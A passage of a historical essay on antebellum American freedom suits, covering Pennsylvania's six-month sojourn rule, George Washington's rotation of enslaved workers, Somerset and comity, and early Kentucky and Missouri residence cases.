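# Sojourn, transit and residence in American freedom suits, from Pennsylvania's six-month rule to Dred Scott and Lemmon

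## What happened in law when an owner took an enslaved person into a free state

A freedom suit was a court action in which a person held as a slave claimed to be legally free. In the United States before the Civil War, some plaintiffs relied on a will or deed that had freed them, or on birth to a free mother. Many others argued that they had become free in a place whose law forbade slavery, after an owner took or sent them there. Courts heard such claims from 1780 to 1860. The outcome depended on how long the person had stayed, why they were there, whether the owner had agreed to the journey, and which state's judges heard the case.

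The disputes arose because slavery was mainly a matter of state law, and owners often crossed between slave states, where the law upheld slavery, and free states, where the law forbade it. They travelled on business, on summer visits and on the way to new land in the West.

### Where slavery was unlawful

| About | States that had abolished slavery or begun to | Territory closed to slavery |
|---|---|---|
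| 1780 | Pennsylvania; Vermont (not yet in the Union) | None |
| 1820 | Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont, Massachusetts, Rhode Island, Connecticut, New York, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Ohio, Indiana, Illinois | What remained of the Northwest Territory; the Louisiana Purchase north of 36°30′, except Missouri |
| 1850 | The same twelve, with Michigan, Iowa, Wisconsin and California | Minnesota and Oregon Territories; the unorganized land north of 36°30′ |

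Several of these states abolished slavery gradually. Pennsylvania's act of 1780 applied to children born after it passed, who still owed years of service. People already enslaved remained so if their owners registered them. New York's legislature began in 1799 with children born after 4 July of that year. *The Lemmon Slave Case* (Gordan, 2006) recounts that the legislature provided in 1817 for the freedom of those born earlier, but until 1841 also gave visiting owners a statutory grace period during which they could keep an enslaved person in the state. In Massachusetts the change came through the courts, where Judge William Cushing reportedly declared in 1783 that slavery was incompatible with the state constitution.

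Congress banned slavery north of the Ohio River in Article VI of the *Ordinance of 1787*, the law for governing the Northwest Territory. The article provided that "there shall be neither slavery nor involuntary servitude in the said territory", except as punishment for crime. It also allowed an owner to reclaim a person who escaped into the territory and who owed labor in one of the original states. The article does not mention a person whom an owner brought in, and lawyers were still arguing about that gap in the 1850s.

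The Northwest Ordinance's ban on slavery owed much to Southern self-interest. According to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *The Northwest Ordinance, 13 July 1787* (2020), the drafter, Nathan Dane of Massachusetts, removed the ban because most of the states then attending Congress were Southern. Southern delegates encouraged him to restore it because they did not want a competing slave economy across the Ohio River. They also had a reason to want the proviso for reclaiming runaway slaves, since free territory would now lie just across the river. The Articles of Confederation, the national charter of the time, provided for the extradition of criminals but not the return of runaways.

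The ban was weak in practice for decades. French settlers already held slaves in the territory, and *Before Dred Scott* (Twitty 2016), a history of the St. Louis freedom suits, describes how later residents, especially in Illinois, kept a form of indentured servitude that closely resembled slavery. A person could therefore live for years on legally free soil while working for an owner who ignored the ban.

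### People who escaped and people whom owners brought

Two months after the Ordinance, the Constitutional Convention adopted a similar rule on fugitives for the whole country. House Divided's *1787 fugitive slave clause* reproduces the text, which covers a person held to labor in one state and "escaping into another". No law of the second state could discharge that person from the labor, and the state had to deliver them up when the owner claimed them. A fugitive therefore could not become legally free by reaching Pennsylvania. The Constitution had no express provision for someone whose owner had brought or sent them there.

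One owner tried to use the clause anyway. In *Ex parte Simmons* (1823), a case before the federal circuit court in Philadelphia, a South Carolina planter had come north in February 1822 with a man he held as a slave, rented a house for one quarter, and stayed more than ten months. When he eventually wanted to take the man back, he asked Justice Bushrod Washington for the certificate of removal that a federal act of 1793 made available to the owners of fugitives. Washington refused. Both the act and the Constitution covered people who had escaped from one state into another, and this man had crossed the line with his owner. Washington added an argument from consequences. If the clause extended to people whom owners brought in, it would override the part of Pennsylvania's abolition act that dealt with them, and the same federal court had already held that part valid. The rule applied even if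 the person, once in the free state, ran away or refused to go home. (Washington also thought the man free under Pennsylvania law, because the stay had passed that state's six-month limit.)

In *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842), a case about a woman who had fled from Maryland, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the owner of a fugitive could seize her in any state and carry her home through any states in between, whatever their own laws provided. The Constitution's fugitive slave clause thus gave an owner who had recaptured a runaway a right of passage, but an owner who was merely travelling with an enslaved servant had no such clause to rely on. According to the reporter's summary of *Prigg*, the starting point for that owner was the general law of nations, under which no country had to recognize the slavery of foreign slaves within its borders.

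### Somerset's case and comity

American lawyers most often cited an English decision on this point, *Somerset v. Stewart*, which the Court of King's Bench in London decided in 1772. Charles Stewart had come to England on business, intending to return to America, and had brought James Somerset to attend him. Somerset left and refused to serve. Stewart forced him aboard a ship in the Thames, whose captain was to take him to Jamaica for sale. The case came up on habeas corpus, a court order requiring anyone holding a person to bring them before a judge and justify the detention, and the captain offered these facts as his justification. Lord Mansfield, the chief justice, held them insufficient. He reasoned that so high an "act of dominion" needed the authority of the law of the country where it took place, and that slavery was so odious that "nothing can be suffered to support it, but positive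 law", meaning law that some authority has laid down, as opposed to general reasons of morality or policy. He found no such law in England, and the court discharged Somerset even though Stewart's visit had been temporary.

Historians disagree about how far the Somerset decision went. Gordan reads it as freeing any slave whom an owner brought to England. *The Long Road to Dred Scott* (Konig 2006) limits the holding to a ban on forcibly removing people from the country, and treats the idea that English soil itself conferred freedom as a popular belief that developed later. The text of the judgment favors Konig, since Mansfield considered only whether the captain had shown sufficient cause for detaining a man for sale abroad. But Mansfield's reasoning is broader than his order. If an owner needs positive law to ship a man to Jamaica, it is hard to see why he would not also need it to lock the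 man in a house in London. Somerset's counsel had argued more generally that slavery exists only under local law and ends when a person enters a country that has no such law. American lawyers for enslaved plaintiffs adopted that argument.

Owners had one good reply, comity, which is one state's voluntary recognition of rights created by another state's law. Konig takes his definition from the legal historian Paul Finkelman, who stresses that a state extends comity out of respect, not obligation. Stewart's counsel, John Dunning, made the practical case for something like it in 1772. He imagined a foreigner whose servant announces on landing that the two are now equals, so neither will serve the other and both miss their dinner. American states that wanted trade and visitors from the South also had practical reasons not to free every enslaved servant brought across the border.

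Comity could also work in favor of freedom. Just as a Philadelphia judge might let a Virginian keep a servant during a short visit out of respect for Virginia's law, a St. Louis judge might treat a woman as free because she had become free under Illinois law. Either judge could stop deferring to the other state's law, and once one side stopped, the other had less reason to continue. Finkelman dates the first signs of that breakdown to the 1820s and thinks the system was well on the way to destroying itself by the 1840s.

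### Transit, sojourn, residence and domicile

A free state that tolerated some visits by slaveholders but not others needed terms to distinguish them. Pennsylvania's act of 1780 already had such terms. It exempted the domestic slaves of "persons passing through or sojourning in this State, and not becoming resident therein".

Suppose that in December 1830 a Kentucky planter sets out for St. Louis with an enslaved woman named Ann, taking the road across southern Illinois. They travel every day until ice closes the Mississippi, then wait three days for the ferry. This is transit, which means passing through a state on the way to somewhere else and stopping no longer than the journey needs. The planter then spends six weeks in a nearby town collecting a debt, while Ann cooks and washes for him. That is a sojourn, a temporary stay for business or pleasure by someone whose home is elsewhere. The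 debtor pays him in land, and the planter builds a cabin, plants a crop and keeps Ann at work on it for a year, though his family and plantation are still in Kentucky. He now has a residence in Illinois because he has been living there for some time, but his domicile, the permanent legal home to which he intends to return, is still Kentucky. If he then sells the plantation and decides to stay in Illinois, his domicile moves there too.

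Ann's days may be much the same throughout, but the length of the stay and, above all, the planter's plans differ, so a court deciding whether she was free had to investigate her owner's intentions. The boundaries were also vague. Six weeks of debt collecting looks like a sojourn, but some judges would have seen the same six weeks spent hiring Ann out to an Illinois farmer as bringing slavery into the state. Courts disagreed on how long a stay, and with what intention, made a residence.

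In *Strader v. Graham*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1851, the lawyers on both sides treated domicile as the dividing line but drew opposite conclusions from it. John Crittenden, for the owner, argued that a visit without a change of domicile could not free anyone. His opponent, a Mr. Jones, answered that all stays short of domicile were of the same kind, however long they lasted, and cited the Israelites' sojourn of four hundred years in Egypt. He argued that even the briefest stay freed an enslaved person if the owner had consented to it.

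### Two separate questions

Suppose now that Ann goes to a lawyer while she is still in Illinois. The court has to decide whether her owner may hold her there or take her away. If she has already gone back to Kentucky, the court has to decide whether she is free in Kentucky. Judges in a slave state might accept that she could have left her owner in Illinois and still hold that she is a slave in Kentucky.

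Grace James, an enslaved woman from Antigua, lived in England in 1822 and 1823 with the family she served, then went back with them. According to Ganz (2025), she later tried to gain her freedom by surrendering herself to customs officers in Antigua as contraband under the laws against the slave trade. The theory, according to Women's Legal Landmarks' *The Slave, Grace (1827)*, was that she had been free in England, so bringing her back into slavery in 1823 had been an illegal importation. The court in Antigua returned her to the man who claimed her, and the Crown appealed to the High Court of Admiralty in London. In 1827 Lord Stowell ruled there that she had been free while she lived in England but had become a slave again on her return. He held that England had no power to alter the law of another jurisdiction.

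Some American courts adopted the doctrine of reattachment, under which a person who had gained freedom in a free state became enslaved again on returning to a slave state. Others followed the rule "once free, always free", under which that freedom survived the return. Serjeant Davy, one of Somerset's lawyers, anticipated the dispute in 1772 when he objected that the law could not permit slavery to be merely "suspended during the pleasure of the master". Mansfield did not need to rule on that objection because Somerset was still in England.

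Under reattachment, a person's freedom depended on staying in a free state, but the owner usually decided where an enslaved person went next. "Once free, always free" required judges in a slave state to let another state's law determine which of their own state's residents were enslaved. Judges in several slave states, including Missouri, accepted this difficulty for years.

### How a claim reached a judge

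In free states, the usual way to seek an enslaved person's release was habeas corpus, as in Somerset's case. Someone, often not the enslaved person, applied to a judge for the writ. The holder then had to file a "return" stating his grounds for holding the person, and the judge either accepted them or ordered a release. Article II of the Northwest Ordinance guaranteed the writ to the territory's inhabitants. Habeas corpus was fast, which mattered when the owner might leave on the next boat. But a release in Ohio settled the person's status there and did not bind Kentucky courts.

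In slave states the claimant more often sued the owner as though for assault. In Missouri, where the procedure is especially well documented, a territorial statute of 1807 allowed a person held in slavery to ask a court for permission to sue as a pauper, and suggested an action for assault and battery and false imprisonment. A statute of 1824 made that form compulsory and added trespass. The plaintiff had to allege that he or she was free and that the defendant was holding him or her in slavery. A free person could sue over such treatment but a slave could not, so the owner would defend himself by pleading that the plaintiff was his slave. The case then became a trial of status, a person's legal condition as free or enslaved.

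Plaintiffs in freedom suits were often not suing for the money. In *Charles, a man of color vs Belina Christy* (1841), in the St. Louis Circuit Court, the papers are headed "Suit for freedom", the claim is for false imprisonment, and the damages are one dollar. In the 1820s the same court allowed Judith Bequette and her children John, Angelique and Edmund to sue as poor persons, and directed an action of assault, battery and false imprisonment in their names.

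Missouri's statutes gave plaintiffs some protection. The judge assigned them a lawyer, and the owner could not lawfully remove them from the court's reach or punish them for suing. If an owner refused to post a bond for good treatment, the sheriff could hire the plaintiff out and hold the wages until the case ended. Suing was still risky. Lucy Ann Delaney, who eventually won, spent twenty months in the city jail waiting for her trial. Black witnesses could not testify in a case involving a white party, and small mistakes could defeat a claim. Vincent's first suit, in 1829, failed because he had named the man who hired his labor instead of the man who claimed to own him. When he filed again, the purported owner, James Duncan, handcuffed him and paddled out into the Mississippi, apparently believing that the court's jurisdiction stopped at the water's edge.

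Twitty's study draws on 282 of these suits, filed in St. Louis between 1814 and 1860. *The Freedom Suits*, from St. Louis Freedom Suits, puts the total above 300 and reports that most plaintiffs relied on time they or their mothers had spent on free soil. An incomplete 1994 survey, cited by Konig, counted 209 petitions, 78 of them successful. The statutes that allowed these plaintiffs to sue did not define who was entitled to freedom, so judges had to decide what kind of stay in a free state was enough.

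## Pennsylvania's six-month limit and the rotation of enslaved workers, 1780 to 1847

Pennsylvania's legislature allowed a visiting owner to keep an enslaved servant in the state for six months, and a servant kept there any longer was free. Because the limit was fixed, judges had less need to inquire into an owner's plans, but owners also knew exactly when to leave.

### Who was free after six months

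The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *An Act for the Gradual Abolition of Slavery* became law on 1 March 1780. Its tenth section, as judges usually numbered it, provided that nobody in Pennsylvania could be a slave except people whose owners registered them that year. It made exceptions for the domestic slaves of delegates to Congress from other states, of foreign ministers and consuls, and of people passing through or sojourning without becoming resident. (It also excepted sailors on ships that no Pennsylvanian owned.) An owner lost the exception by selling the slave to an inhabitant. Travellers and sojourners, but not the officials, also lost it if the slave was "retained in this state longer than six months".

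| The enslaved person | Effect of staying more than six months |
|---|---|
| Came as the domestic servant of a traveller or sojourner | Free |
| Came with a member of Congress from another state, a foreign minister or a consul | None while the owner kept the post |
| Came with an owner who lived in Pennsylvania or meant to settle there | No wait needed: free at once (expressly so from 1788) |
| Belonged to a Pennsylvanian who had registered him or her in 1780 | None |
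| Had run away from an owner in another state | None |
| Came in without the owner's authority | None, under a ruling of 1821 |

The Assembly foresaw that owners might evade the act by freeing people on paper and binding them to serve for decades, so it capped such contracts at seven years for adults. The act did not address owners who left the state just before the six-month limit and then came back.

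### Randolph's workers and the president's household

Philadelphia became the national capital again in 1790, and George Washington moved there in November with eight enslaved people from Mount Vernon. Lawler, in *President's House Slavery*, lists them as Moll, Austin, Ona (or Oney) Judge, Giles, Paris, Christopher Sheels, Hercules and Richmond. The exceptions in the 1780 act did not mention the president because the office did not yet exist. In 1791 the Assembly considered a bill to exempt all federal officers, but its sponsors withdrew it after the Pennsylvania Abolition Society objected.

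On 5 April 1791, while Washington was touring the South, his secretary, Tobias Lear, wrote to him with news from Edmund Randolph, the attorney general. Three people whom Randolph held as slaves had told him that they would claim their freedom the next day. Randolph had called on Martha Washington to warn her that the enslaved adults in her household might do the same once they had been in Pennsylvania for six months.

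Washington replied from Richmond a week later, in *Letter from George Washington to Tobias Lear*. He thought his position differed from Randolph's, because Randolph had taken an oath of citizenship in Pennsylvania to practise in its courts, whereas "my residence is incidental as an Officer of Government only". He was not sure the difference would help him, and asked Lear to get the best advice available. If any of the enslaved workers in the household could claim freedom, Lear was to send them home. All except Hercules and Paris were "dower" slaves, who belonged to the estate of Martha Washington's first husband, and Washington expected to have to pay for any who became free. He also feared that "the idea of freedom might be too great a temptation". He wanted the move made "under pretext that may deceive both them and the Public", suggested using a trip home by his wife, and told Lear to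 share his instructions only with her.

Lear then consulted Randolph, without revealing that he had heard from the president. Lear's report of 24 April is the fullest surviving account of how a good lawyer of the time understood the rule. NVCC's *George Washington's Dilemma over Pennsylvania's Act for Gradual Abolition of Slavery* reprints it with the rest of the exchange. Randolph thought that six months in the state freed a slave whatever the reason for the visit, and that a slave whose owner became a citizen was free immediately. Washington had supposed that the younger members of the household were too young to claim. Randolph answered that anyone under eighteen could apply to the overseers of the poor, local officials who would bind them to a master, normally the same one, until they turned eighteen. After that the master could not take them out of the state without their consent. The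 abolition society had decided not to help the slaves of federal officers, but other Philadelphians would.

Randolph also suggested avoiding the limit by having the workers leave Pennsylvania before the six months were up, even "for a single day", because "a new era would commence on their return".

In *Washington, the Enslaved, and the 1780 Law*, Lawler points out that Randolph, or Lear in reporting Randolph's advice, mistakenly applied the six-month limit to members of Congress, whom the act expressly exempted. The mistake did not matter for the president's purposes.

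Most of the household's enslaved workers were easy to move. Giles and Paris had gone south with the president in March. Austin was already visiting his wife at Mount Vernon, and Richmond, who was about twelve, was to sail for Virginia the day after Lear wrote. Martha Washington took her maid Ona Judge and Christopher Sheels to Trenton, New Jersey, on 17 May and brought them back on the 19th. Lear disliked these arrangements and told Washington that he would never have taken steps "to prolong the slavery of a human being" if he had not been confident that Washington would eventually free them.

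Hercules, the cook, was harder to send home. Lear planned to offer him an early trip back, and thought a refusal would be strong proof that he meant to claim his freedom. Someone told Hercules the real reason for the trip. He said he was mortified that anyone doubted his loyalty, and Martha Washington, to show that she didn't doubt it, let him stay until the six months had expired. He left for Virginia on 6 June, probably a few days past the limit, since Washington had put the end of the six months at about the end of May.

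Hercules was then free under the wording of the act. Lawler argues that Hercules still needed to register with the overseers of the poor, and that he lost the chance when he went home. But the act does not require this of adults, and Lear's account of Randolph's advice mentions the overseers only in connection with people under eighteen. Hercules may have had other reasons for not going to a judge. *Slavery in the North, Washington, and Oney Judge* suggests that he stayed silent because claiming freedom would have permanently separated him from his children.

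The Washington family made fourteen trips from Philadelphia to Mount Vernon between March 1791 and October 1796, by Lawler's count, and used them to keep any enslaved worker from completing six months in Pennsylvania. The National Park Service and Dickinson College date Ona Judge's escape to 21 May 1796. She left the house while the family was packing for one of these trips. She was to be given to Martha Washington's granddaughter, and she later explained that "if I went back to Virginia, I should never get my liberty". Black friends in Philadelphia had already taken in her belongings, and she sailed to New Hampshire. Hercules escaped from Mount Vernon in February 1797.

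The National Park Service removed exhibits on slavery from the site of the house in January 2026, and in June an appeals court vacated an order to restore them, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Court Orders Exhibits on Enslavement Restored in Philadelphia* (2026). Karbal's *Trump administration notches another victory in case on slavery exhibits* (2026) reports that a judge of that court refused the city's request for a rehearing in September.

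### Continuous and cumulative counting

Randolph's single day worked only if the six months had to be continuous. The act did not state that they did.

Suppose a Virginian on a long visit brings an enslaved maid named Sarah to Philadelphia on 1 December 1790. Six calendar months would end on 1 June 1791, after 182 days. On 17 May, after 167 days, he takes her to Trenton, and they return on the 19th. If the six months must be continuous, her count restarts on her return and she reaches the limit on 19 November. If separate stays add up, she needs fifteen more days and reaches it on 3 June. The trip delays her freedom by more than five months under the continuous count and by two days under the cumulative one.

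If the owner takes Sarah across the river again for the night of 10 November, the continuous six-month count restarts and runs until 11 May 1792. By then she will have lived in Pennsylvania for more than seventeen months, with three nights away, and still have no claim.

Pennsylvania's judges twice considered how to count the six months, and the owner won both times. *The Commonwealth v. Chambre*, decided by the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania in 1794, concerned a widow who had fled the burning of Cap Français in Saint-Domingue with two enslaved women, Magdalen and Zare. Mrs. Chambre lived in Philadelphia for five calendar months and three weeks, then moved to Burlington, New Jersey, allegedly to avoid the act. The two women ran back to Philadelphia and claimed to be free. Their lawyers argued that "months" meant lunar months of 28 days, six of which had passed before the move, and that the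 court should prefer that reading to protect liberty and prevent evasion. The judges ruled without hearing Mrs. Chambre's lawyer out. They held that the legislature meant calendar months, found "nothing illegal, or improper" in her conduct, and sent the women back to her. An owner could therefore avoid the act by leaving the state a week before six calendar months had passed. Mrs. Chambre had not, however, brought anyone back to Pennsylvania to start a new count.

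In *Butler v. Delaplaine* (1821), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania considered whether the six months could be cumulative. Norman Bruce had leased a Maryland farm, together with the people enslaved on it, to a tenant. One of those people, Charity, later came into Pennsylvania, and the lawyers arguing for her freedom wanted to add her separate stays together. Justice Duncan refused. He reasoned that the six months had to be unbroken, like the year's service that entitled a laborer to poor relief and the twenty-one years of possession that barred a claim to land.

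Duncan's practical argument concerned the mineral springs at York and Bedford, where families from Maryland and Virginia spent their summers with the same servants year after year. If their stays were added together, a servant who came for three months each summer would reach the limit at the end of the second summer. Duncan thought that this would amount to shutting the visitors out. That is a reasonable objection to adding up summer holidays, but it does not justify taking a servant to Trenton for a night to restart the six months. Duncan recognised the difference, remarking that "fraudulent shuffling backwards and forwards" between Pennsylvania and Maryland might be a fraud on the law and "would present a different question". He left that question open because there was no sign of such shuffling in Charity's case.

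(Charity lost on another ground too. The jury had to decide whether Bruce had authorized anyone to take her out of Maryland, and found for the other side. Duncan held that a slave whom someone brought in without the owner's consent was in the position of a runaway. Otherwise, he argued, a thief could free a man by stealing him.)

In Alexandria, then part of the District of Columbia, the rule expressly allowed separate stays to be added together. It applied to a slave whose owner kept him there for a whole year "or so long, at different times, as amounted to one year", as quoted in *Simmons v. Gird* (1814), a case in the U.S. Circuit Court for the District of Columbia. The plaintiff still lost, because he could reach a year only by including time he had spent away at sea. The Pennsylvania act had no similar wording, which gives some support to Duncan's reading, since a legislature that wanted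 stays to be added together could have said so.

### Whether the 1788 amendment outlawed rotation

Historians' websites commonly say that rotation was already illegal when Washington arrived. Lawler describes a 1788 amendment as forbidding non-residents to rotate their slaves out of the state, and dates the Washingtons' violations from 1791. *Slavery in the North, Washington, and Oney Judge* goes further, saying that Washington broke the law "knowingly and repeatedly". The museum at Mount Vernon, his former estate, argues that the amendment's provision on settlers did not affect the Washingtons because they were only temporary residents. That may well be right, but the wording about moving people out of the state is in a different section.

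The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *An Act to Explain and Amend an Act* (1788) first denied the exception for sojourners to owners who lived in Pennsylvania or came to settle there. Anyone they brought in was free immediately. The next section prohibited taking a slave out of the state to change the person's "place of abode or residence", to keep a pregnant woman away until she gave birth, or to bring the person back "after the expiration of six months" from when he or she was "first brought into this state". These prohibitions did not apply if the slave had consented in a private examination before two justices of the peace.

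The offence depended on whether the owner intended to change the enslaved person's abode. *An Act to Explain and Amend an Act*, a summary on the Afrolumens Project history site, is therefore too broad in presenting the provision as a ban on removing any enslaved person without consent. The wording about abode fits rotation poorly, because two days in Trenton did not change a person's abode, and a servant who was only visiting Philadelphia had arguably kept her abode in Virginia throughout.

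By the words about bringing someone back, the Assembly probably meant the slaves of visitors, since people who came with residents or settlers were already free. The section excused only those in "the last exception" of the 1780 act, so sojourners were not exempt. In *Commonwealth ex rel. Lewis v. Holloway* (1814), Chief Justice Tilghman of the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania took that phrase to mean members of Congress, foreign ministers and consuls.

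Read literally, however, the section covered only a return after six months from first arrival. Sarah's owner brought her back from Trenton on 19 May, before her six months ended on 1 June, so the section did not cover that trip, though it did cover his trip in November. If Washington was right that his household's six months ended in late May, Ona Judge and Christopher Sheels returned from Trenton too early to be covered. Hercules, whom Lear sent to Virginia in June with a plan for his return, seems to have been covered, and so were the round trips of later years. It would be odd if the Assembly had meant to permit an evasion within the first six months and forbid a later one, so a judge might have read the section broadly enough to cover both. A judge might also have hesitated to do so because the section imposed a penalty.

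Owners could also argue that a visitor's servant had no benefits under Pennsylvania law until the six months were over, so the penalty for a removal "whereby such slave or servant would lose those benefits and privileges" did not apply before then. This argument seems weak, because it would leave the words about bringing people back with almost no effect.

If Washington did break the law, he was liable to a penalty of £75 for each offence. Anyone could sue for it, with half going to the plaintiff and half to the local poor. The act did not free the enslaved person in such cases. Elsewhere it did free people whom settlers brought in and children whose owners failed to register their births, so the omission was probably deliberate. An illegally rotated worker could therefore remain enslaved unless a court treated the trip as a fraud and ignored it.

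No court appears to have decided any of this. The report of Mrs. Chambre's case does not mention the amendment, although the judges declared her conduct lawful six years after the Assembly passed it. In *Respublica v. Richards* (1795), Chief Justice M'Kean of the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania told a jury that the amendment had not repealed a visitor's right to keep a slave for six months and carry him away. But the defendant was on trial under a separate section against kidnapping, and nobody was trying to restart the six-month count. Duncan's 1821 remark about shuffling left the issue open.

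The common statement is roughly half right. The Assembly did prohibit some rotation, probably including much of what the Washingtons did after the spring of 1791, but it did not clearly prohibit the trip to Trenton, and it did not make freedom the remedy for a violation. The evidence that Washington knowingly broke the amendment is even weaker. The letters of April 1791 prove that he wanted to avoid the six-month limit and to hide that aim, but they contain nothing about the restriction on removal. If Lear reported the attorney general's advice fully, the attorney general had overlooked that restriction or thought it irrelevant.

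### Officeholders, residents and sojourners in court

*Slavery in the North, Washington, and Oney Judge* also argues in the president's defence that the state seems to have intended to exempt federal officers generally. The courts read the exemption for Congress generously. In the *Holloway* case, Langdon Cheves, a congressman from South Carolina, had rented a house in Germantown and kept a man named Lewis there for more than six months in 1813, largely while Congress was in recess. Lewis's lawyers argued that the exemption had lapsed with the old Congress of the Confederation, or at least covered only the time a member needed for public business. Tilghman rejected both arguments. He reasoned that the new Congress did the same sort of work as the old, and that for ten years its southern members had kept slaves in Philadelphia undisturbed. He also doubted that the legislature meant to pass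 a law that would drive Congress out of the state. The judges returned Lewis to jail.

Tilghman's reasoning would have been hard to extend to a president, because it relied on wording that named members of Congress, and the 1780 act named no executive officer except the representatives of foreign countries. The failed bill of 1791 also suggests that legislators at the time thought an exemption would need new wording.

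The exemption for members of Congress applied only while they held office. Pierce Butler represented South Carolina in Congress for most of the period from 1794 to 1805 and kept a house in Philadelphia throughout, with an enslaved servant named Ben. For two of those years he was out of Congress and sat in the South Carolina legislature. A Pennsylvania court released Ben on habeas corpus in 1805, and Butler's suit over the loss came before Justice Bushrod Washington in the Circuit Court for the District of Pennsylvania as *Butler v. Hopper* (1806). Washington held that Butler had lost the exemption during the two-year gap. The exception for sojourners did not apply either, because the jury had found that Butler resided in Philadelphia.

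Ben was freed because of where his owner, Butler, resided, and the six-month limit had little to do with it. Butler spent from October to May or June of every year on his plantations and always took Ben with him, so Ben was in Philadelphia for only four or five months at a time and may never have reached six continuous months. Justice Washington admitted that Butler's house, his long visits and his seat in the legislature were of "prodigious weight" as evidence that he had not moved his domicile from South Carolina. But a man could leave an estate behind and still settle somewhere else, and the jury might have heard other evidence that Butler had done so.

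Under the decision, rotating enslaved workers out of the state did not help an owner who had become a resident, because there was no six-month period to interrupt. George Washington had a stronger claim than Butler to be a non-resident, since he had a house in Philadelphia because his office required it and he meant to go home when his term ended. A jury could still have found him a resident because his family kept house in the city for more than six years, which is perhaps one reason he preferred not to have the question argued in public.

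In *Ex parte Simmons*, the case of the South Carolina planter who overstayed the limit, the length of the stay alone decided the outcome. The Circuit Court, E. D. Pennsylvania did not need to find that Simmons had settled in Philadelphia, because the exception for sojourners stopped applying after six months. Simmons had not tried to take the enslaved man home during that time, so there was no interruption of the six months to consider.

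### The repeal of 1847

The legislature abolished the grace period in 1847. *An Act*, as printed in the Carlisle Herald & Expositor that June, repealed the part of the 1780 law that allowed owners to bring slaves into Pennsylvania and keep them for six months, "or for any period of time whatsoever". The general rule of 1780 then applied to a visitor's servant from the day of arrival, so an owner could no longer restart the six months with a trip to New Jersey. The repeal also seems broad enough to have ended congressmen's privilege of keeping slaves in the state without a time limit.

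The same section removed the old ban on a slave's testimony against a free person. That could matter a good deal to a claimant whose case depended on the owner's arrival date and plans. Other sections forbade state judges to hear claims to runaways under the federal act of 1793 and barred owners from holding runaways in the state's jails. Lawler also credits the legislature with freeing the last people enslaved in Pennsylvania that year, fewer than a hundred, though no clause in the printed act expressly does so.

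New York had repealed its nine-month grace period in 1841, so by 1847 neither state allowed a visiting owner any fixed time. The Pennsylvania repeal did not separately mention owners who were only passing through. Whether such owners still had any rights was in dispute by 1855, when Jane Johnson left the man who held her while he was travelling through Philadelphia.

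## Residence and freedom in the courts of slave states, 1818 to 1837

Pennsylvania's six-month limit helped people who were still in Pennsylvania and could get to a judge there. Many others sued only after an owner had taken them back to a slave state. In *Slaves as Plaintiffs*, Brophy (2017) dates one such petition, by a woman named Winny in St. Louis, to about 1818. Over the next two decades, the highest courts of Kentucky, Missouri and Louisiana upheld the freedom of people who had lived on free soil. They agreed on cases in which the owner had settled in a free state or territory but differed over shorter stays.

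### Lydia's seven years in Indiana

Lydia was born into slavery in Kentucky in 1805. Two years later her owner, John Warrick, took her and her mother, Flora, to Indiana Territory and settled there. The Northwest Ordinance banned slavery in the territory, but the territorial legislature had just passed an act that let newcomers keep Black workers for long fixed terms. An adult had to agree to the term before a clerk. If the adult refused, the owner had sixty days to take them back to a slave state. A girl under fifteen had to serve until she was thirty-two. Warrick recorded a twenty-year agreement with Flora and registered Lydia. In 1814 he sold his rights in Lydia to another Indiana resident. Two sales later she was back in Kentucky, where John Rankin claimed to own her. He had known where she had lived when he bought her.

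In *Rankin v. Lydia* (1820), the Court of Appeals of Kentucky, then the state's highest court, held that Lydia was free. Judge Mills disclaimed any reliance on "the general principles of liberty, which we all admire". He reasoned that slavery in Kentucky rested on positive law and had no basis in natural law or the unwritten common law. An owner who relied on written law therefore had to accept written law that went against him, including the Northwest Ordinance. Nobody could have owned Lydia in Indiana, because no Kentuckian had any claim to her at the time and Warrick was living under a law that forbade slavery. Warrick's right was "not only suspended, but ceased to exist". To win, Rankin needed a Kentucky law that turned a free person back into a slave. Mills knew of none, and he mocked the idea that the state's "noxious atmosphere" could re-enslave her without one.

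Rankin's side argued that Lydia had never enjoyed freedom in Indiana, so there was nothing to enforce. Mills answered that a right can be enforced even if its holder has never enjoyed it, just as an heir can recover land from an intruder who has always denied the heir's title. Rankin's side argued that Kentucky need not enforce another government's penalties, but Mills did not think Lydia's freedom was a penalty, since the right to her labor had passed to her. They also argued that she still owed years of service under the Indiana act. The court did not decide whether she did, because Rankin was claiming her as a slave for life, and Warrick had given up any such claim when he registered her as a temporary servant.

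Rankin's lawyer argued that if seven years in Indiana could free Lydia, an hour there could free anyone, including a servant sent across the river from Kentucky on an errand and the slaves of officers who had marched through in the recent war. Mills spent longest on this argument and denied that the two cases were alike. He relied on Vattel, an eighteenth-century authority on the law of nations, who held that a traveller's property stays under the law of his own country, while a person who settles in a new country becomes subject to all of its laws. Mills concluded that the Ordinance applied to the slaves of "inhabitants and settlers" but not to those of travellers and sojourners.

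This is a strained reading of the slavery article, which bans slavery "in the said territory" whoever the owner is. Mills took the words about inhabitants and settlers from other parts of the Ordinance. But his distinction allowed the court to free Lydia without endangering ordinary travel across the Ohio, and he thought Kentucky's slaveholders would benefit. Indiana forbade anyone to remove its Black residents without their consent. If Kentucky's judges ignored the rights of people removed in violation of that law, Indiana might retaliate by detaining the slaves of Kentuckians passing through.

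### Winny and Lunsford, 1824

Winny's owners took her from Carolina to Illinois around the late 1790s, kept her there as a slave for three or four years, and then moved to Missouri. (According to the Missouri State Archives, the journey began in Kentucky in 1795.) By the time a St. Louis jury found for her in 1822, Phoebe Whitesides had held her in Missouri for about twenty years. The trial judge had told the jurors to free Winny if Whitesides and her husband had lived in Illinois intending to make it their home and Winny's.

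On appeal in *Winny v. Whitesides* (1824), the Supreme Court of Missouri first had to decide whether Congress had the power to ban slavery in the Northwest Territory. Judge Tompkins thought that only the states could have objected to the ban, and they had accepted the territory and profited from selling its land. In his view, a settler who had lived there under the Northwest Ordinance could hardly dispute it afterwards.

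Whitesides's lawyers then argued that even if Winny had become free in Illinois, her owner's right revived, or "reattached", in Missouri unless she had gone to court before leaving. They compared her to a horse that a man loses under some foreign law and may take back if he finds it at home. Tompkins rejected both the rule about the horse and the comparison. He cited the Dutch jurist Huber for the principle that personal rights acquired in one place go with the person everywhere. An Illinois judgment would have been evidence of Winny's freedom but could not have created it.

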